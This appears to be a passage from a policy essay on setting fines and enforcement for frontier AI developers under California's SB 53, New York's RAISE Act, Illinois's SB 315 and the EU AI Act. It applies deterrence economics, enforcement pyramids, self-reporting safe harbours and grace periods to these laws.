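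A regulator with a good method may still apply it poorly. *Profiting from Pollution*, an article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, examined hundreds of emissions violations over several decades and concluded that the EPA does not penalise them effectively.

### The chance of being caught

A penalty equal to the gain is fair to competitors once the authorities have caught the violator, but it is too small to deter a firm that expects to escape. The economist Gary Becker showed why in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which treats offenders as people who weigh what they gain against the likely punishment. Let F be the fine and p the chance of having to pay it. A firm that breaks the rule gains G for certain and loses pF on average, so the fine deters it only if:

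pF > G, or equally F > G/p

With a gain of $50 million and a one in four chance of being caught, the fine must exceed $200 million.

| Fine (F) | Expected fine (pF) when p = 0.25 | Average result of breaking the rule |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $12.5 million | A gain of $37.5 million |
| $200 million | $50 million | No gain or loss |
| $240 million | $60 million | A loss of $10 million |

The formula assumes that the company knows its odds of being penalized and cares only about the average result. Executives who fear a scandal may comply even if the fine is smaller than the formula requires. Others may risk a violation because they expect to collect their bonuses and leave before any penalty arrives.

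A fine that deters most firms can still leave compliant ones at a disadvantage. Suppose four developers each gain $50 million by breaking the rule, and the authorities catch one and fine it $240 million. The fine exceeds the combined gains of all four, but the three that weren't caught each keep $50 million that their compliant competitors lack, and a higher fine on the fourth would not reduce those gains.

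Only better detection can fix this. If inspectors caught four violators in five, the fine would have to exceed only $62.5 million, and far fewer firms would keep their gains. Becker's analysis implies that a government can save money by inspecting less and fining more, since inspectors cost more than large fines. That may deter equally well in theory, but it is worse for compliant firms. It also conflicts with Macrory's principle of proportionate penalties, and a judge may hesitate to fine a company four times what it gained just because others escaped.

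For catastrophic risks, the probability of punishment, p, should be the chance of detecting a missing precaution before any accident. If a state punished only disasters, and a developer that gained $50 million by skipping precautions had a 1 per cent chance of causing one, the fine would have to exceed $5 billion to deter it. The fine would also come too late to protect the victims.

### What the laws allow

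American frontier AI laws set maximum fines in dollars, while the EU's maximum grows with the company.

| Law | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The same as New York, plus $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement |
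| Article 101 of the EU's AI Act | 3 per cent of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* gives that state's limit on fines, and the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026) gives New York's. The California, New York and Illinois laws all tie the fine to the severity of the violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. In Illinois, a developer can also be fined for not having the yearly audit.

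A developer with a turnover of $40 billion could face a fine of up to $1.2 billion in the EU. A single violation of SB 53 carries a maximum fine of $1 million, or 0.0025 per cent of that turnover. If the developer has a one in four chance of being caught, a $1 million fine deters only violations that would gain it less than $250,000, which is about three months' pay for one good engineer by Thomas's estimate of AI salaries.

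At the same chance of detection, the EU's maximum fine is high enough to deter any company with a turnover above about $6.7 billion from seeking the $50 million gain. However, the European Commission's *Article 101* allows a fine only if the developer acted intentionally or negligently. The offences listed in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* also include obstruction, such as giving misleading information or denying the Commission access to a model. Without fines for obstruction, a company could lower its chance of being caught by refusing to cooperate.

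American legislators considered larger fines before settling on these. An analysis for the California Legislature shows that amendments cut the maximum in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million. New York cut its maximums from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have capped fines at a share of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, 10 per cent for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes. For a model that took $1 billion of computing power to train, those limits would have been $100 million and $300 million, and they would have risen as models became more expensive to train.

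Besides fines, a violator may face lawsuits from victims, lose cautious customers, or face a claim under older laws, like the one California brought against OpenAI in November 2026. These losses add to the expected penalty, but they tend to follow incidents that hurt someone or make the news, so a developer that quietly skips a test may never face them.

### How to count violations

The effect of a limit "per violation" depends on what counts as one violation, and SB 53 does not define it. Suppose a developer promises three safeguards in its framework, then runs a model for 90 days without any of them. The maximum fine could be any of these:

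| What counts as one violation | Number | California | New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole episode | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Each missing safeguard | 3 | $3 million | $7 million |
| Each day | 90 | $90 million | $268 million |
| Each missing safeguard on each day | 270 | $270 million | $808 million |

The figures for New York and Illinois assume that the higher penalty rate applies to every violation after the first, even in the same lawsuit. A court might decide that it applies only to a company that has already lost a case, which would make the maximum closer to California's.

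The same conduct could therefore bring a trivial fine or one large enough to deter. The wording of the Illinois General Assembly's SB 315 gives some support to the smaller figures. It charges $1,000 "for each day" that a developer fails to file its disclosure statement, but has no such wording for the larger fines. A defence lawyer could argue that legislators who wanted the larger fines to grow daily would have said so. The daily fine itself adds up to only $365,000 a year.

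California's older consumer laws allow a fine of only $2,500 per violation, but the total can be large because of how violations are counted. In a 1973 case about door-to-door sales of encyclopaedias, the state's supreme court counted one violation for each person who had heard the false claims. If a developer misled a million customers about its safety tests, the same approach would allow a fine of up to $2.5 billion. A judge would probably impose much less, but these laws may still deter a large developer more than SB 53 does.

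Legislators could remove most of the doubt by stating that each day and each missing safeguard counts as a separate violation, or by requiring every fine to be at least as large as the violator's gain. The second option is better because it ties the fine to that gain, however many violations there are. A daily fine can be far too large for a harmless mistake that nobody noticed for a year, and too small for a single release that brought in billions of dollars in sales.

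### Persuasion before punishment

A regulator that imposed the largest possible fine for every mistake would waste money and make honest companies defensive. *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, instead proposes a pyramid of enforcement, with persuasion at the wide base, then warnings, civil penalties and criminal penalties, and the loss of a licence at the top. The regulator starts at the bottom, moves up if a firm does not cooperate, and comes back down when it does.

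Most cases should end near the base, because many firms comply once they understand the rule, and persuasion takes few resources. But persuasion works partly because firms know the regulator can escalate if they don't comply. If the regulator had no serious penalty at the top, a cynical company could ignore its advice. The regulator also needs milder measures, because it would seldom dare to use a serious penalty if it had nothing else, and companies would notice.

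In Macrory's time, British regulators carried out at least 2.8 million inspections a year and sent about 400,000 warning letters. They also issued about 145,000 statutory notices (legally binding orders, such as an instruction to fix a fault) and brought about 25,000 prosecutions each year. But Macrory thought that small and law-abiding businesses often felt more of the burden of enforcement than rogue traders did. He also worried that firms did not take warning letters seriously because regulators failed to follow them up, and he suggested checking some of them at random.

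For a frontier developer, the steps might be as follows:

| What the developer does | What the regulator does |
|---|---|
| Leaves a required item out of a report by mistake | Explains the rule and sets a short deadline |
| Misses the deadline | Issues a binding order and recovers any gain |
| Ignores the order, or knowingly skips a required safeguard | Imposes a fine large enough to deter |
| Repeats or hides a dangerous breach | Stops the release or use of the model, and pursues the executives responsible |

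A regulator should sometimes skip the mildest sanctions. Macrory would allow a punitive penalty for a single breach with very serious consequences, even if a milder one might have brought the firm back into compliance. A developer that knowingly leaves the weights of a dangerous model unprotected should not get a warning letter first, because a thief needs only one opportunity to steal them.

Under SB 53, California's attorney general can write to a company or sue it, but has no power to issue a binding order in between. The European Commission is better equipped because it can demand specific measures before it resorts to a fine or a recall. Macrory's report suggests another intermediate step, the "enforceable undertaking", in which a company makes a legally binding promise to put things right instead of facing prosecution. A regulator could combine it with a fine. An undertaking would suit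 a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, where OpenAI could have bound itself to a clearer rule and an outside test of the model's autonomy.

Macrory also warned against giving regulators perverse incentives. Illinois puts fines under SB 315 into a fund connected with its attorney general's office. That could give the office a reason to prefer fines to persuasion, but the fines are so low that the effect is probably small.

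### Credit for following a code

Companies that comply could face lower penalties when they make an honest mistake. The EU is already moving in this direction. The Commission has promised signatories of its code "increased trust", and under Article 101 of the AI Act it must take commitments in a code into account when it sets a fine.

Reducing fines for companies that sign a code can make it profitable for them to break the rules. Suppose the normal fine is $240 million and signatories pay 40 per cent less, or $144 million. With a one in four chance of being caught, a signatory's expected fine is $36 million. If breaking a rule saves it $50 million, it can expect to gain $14 million. Companies with poor safety records would then have the most reason to sign.

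The discount can work if the code makes violations easier to detect. If signatories admit outside auditors who raise the chance of detection to one in two, the expected fine rises to $72 million and the discount does not weaken deterrence. A regulator should therefore give credit for inspections and evidence, never for a signature alone. It can also limit the discount to the gravity component, so that every violator repays its whole gain.

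SB 813, California's law on organisations that assess AI models, gives developers modest credit for being audited. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, under which an audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that a model caused harm. A developer can show the court its audit, but the victim can still argue that the developer was careless. The earlier version gave certified companies much broader protection from lawsuits. The law firm Pillsbury explains that the only exception was for intentional misconduct, so a certified company that was reckless could have escaped liability.

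Illinois offers another kind of credit, which spares companies from complying twice. A developer can meet its duties under SB 315 by following a federal standard that the state has recognised as equivalent, including on outside audits. If it then fails to meet the federal standard, it breaks Illinois law. The public loses little, because the developer still has to do the safety work.

### Safe harbour for companies that report themselves

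A safe harbour for self-reporting protects a company that reveals its own breach. It can help even without more inspectors, because the company often knows about a problem long before anyone else.

The size of the protection for firms that report themselves matters. Suppose a developer discovers it has gained $50 million by breaking a rule. If it stays silent, it faces a one in four chance of a $240 million fine, an expected cost of $60 million. If it reports itself, it must repay the $50 million and pay a further $5 million. Reporting costs $5 million less than silence, which gives the developer a reason to come forward. It also has no reason to break the rule on purpose and report itself later, because it would end up $5 million worse off than if it had complied.

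Full immunity would upset this balance. A company could break the rule, keep the $50 million, and confess when an inspection seemed likely. That would be unfair to competitors that had paid for their precautions on time.

Companies might also report only what is about to become public. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI disclosed its role five days after the victim had announced the attack. Early disclosure still helps investigators, but a safe harbour should give much less credit once the victim or a regulator has found the problem. It also should not protect a company that repeatedly reports the same failure without fixing it. Victims should keep their right to compensation even if the state waives its fine, because the state has no good reason to waive a claim that belongs to someone else.

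SB 53 contains no such safe harbour, but it makes reporting less risky for companies in another way. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) shows that incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so competitors and journalists cannot use that law to obtain copies. Confidentiality protects a company's reputation and trade secrets without reducing its fine. But as with INPO's confidential warnings, the public may not hear of a danger in time.

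### Warning periods

Companies may need time to understand a new law, and a warning period lets them correct a breach before they face a fine. The EU gave developers of general-purpose models a year before enforcement began, and New York delayed enforcement of the RAISE Act until January 2027.

Grace periods favour companies that wait. If a developer postpones a $40 million security upgrade for a year and earns 10 per cent on the money, it is $4 million better off than a competitor that paid on time. If the law gives every violator a warning before any penalty, the developer can delay the upgrade without penalty until an inspector arrives, which may take several years or never happen.

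A grace period after a warning would be fairer with two limits. The warning could suspend the punitive part of a fine but still require the violator to repay what it had gained since the duty began. The grace period could also exclude breaches that might cause irreversible harm, such as leaving unreleased model weights without basic protection. A company that has misunderstood a reporting form can reasonably have a month to correct the mistake.

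### How fines can reward weak promises

New York and Illinois, like California, allow fines for developers that fail to follow their own frameworks. These fines give developers a reason to keep their promises vague, and larger fines give them a stronger one.

Consider a developer choosing between two frameworks. The strict one commits it to ten weeks of tests by outside experts for each new model, which costs $50 million a year. The vague one commits it to "appropriate testing", which costs $10 million. The company intends to keep whichever promise it makes. With the strict framework, though, it has a one in ten chance each year of missing a test by accident. If the chance of detection is one in four and the fine is $240 million, accidental breaches cost it an average of $6 million a year:

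0.1 × 0.25 × $240 million = $6 million

The strict framework therefore costs the company $56 million a year. The vague one costs $10 million, because an outsider could hardly prove that the company had broken it. Doubling the fine to $480 million raises the cost of the strict framework to $62 million but doesn't change the cost of the vague one. The larger fine makes the company more careful to keep a strict promise but less willing to make one.

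A common minimum standard would correct much of this. Suppose the law required eight weeks of outside testing from every developer, at a cost of $40 million, with the same fine and the same risk of an accidental breach. A company that promised nothing more would pay $46 million a year. One that promised the full ten weeks would pay $56 million if the heavy fine applied only to the legal minimum. The gap would shrink from $46 million to $10 million. A larger fine would no longer widen it, because both companies would be equally exposed to it.

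Penalties should be lighter when a company breaks a promise that went beyond the minimum. A company that completed only one of the two extra weeks it promised could have to explain the shortfall publicly and correct it, without a fine. It should still face a fine if it falsely claimed to have run tests. SB 53 already treats such false statements as a separate breach, so legislators would not have to invent this distinction.

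The minimum is difficult to set, because if it is too low, companies may treat it as all that society expects and drop their better practices. If it names particular tests, newer models may make them obsolete within months. California's November 2026 recommendations would have the state base its standard on national and international ones, which would make it easier to update but leave it dependent on the quality of those standards. Even an imperfect minimum, such as requiring outside tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons, would protect developers that already arrange such tests from competitors that don't.

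### Whether large fines discourage candour or burden small firms

Companies may hide problems if admitting them could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Engineers may stop writing down their doubts, and lawyers may insist on reading every safety report before the company shares it. INPO's officials made a similar argument for keeping its inspections of nuclear plants confidential.

The law should treat honest reports leniently, but it need not keep all fines low. Suppose that reporting an incident would cost a developer $20 million in lost sales and legal fees. Under SB 53, failing to report it can cost at most $1 million if the state counts it as one violation, so a company concerned only with money would not report it. A much larger fine for concealment would encourage reporting, as long as companies that reported promptly received a smaller fine for the incident itself. The law must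 also make clear which incidents to report, or careful companies will protect themselves by overwhelming the regulator with trivial reports.

The other common objection is that heavy fines could ruin small developers. SB 53 avoids most of this problem because its fines apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, for which a $1 million fine is at most 0.2 per cent of revenue. The EU's rules could be much harsher because they cap fines at 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For any company with a turnover below €500 million, the cap is €15 million, which would be three quarters of a year's sales for a developer with a turnover of €20 million. The Commission has to keep each fine proportionate, but investors may still worry about the maximum.

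Macrory wanted regulators to consider a firm's size when they choose a penalty, and the EPA has a separate model, ABEL, for estimating what a violator can afford. A regulator could reduce the gravity component for a small developer or let the developer repay its gain in instalments. Cancelling the repayment would be unfair to other small developers that had paid for precautions.

Some firms have too little money for any fine to deter them. If a startup has $30 million and stands to gain $50 million by skipping its safety work, a $200 million fine would deter it no more than a $30 million one. The regulator would have to inspect the startup's model and be able to block its release, or require the startup to carry insurance, so that an insurer with money at stake would check its precautions first.
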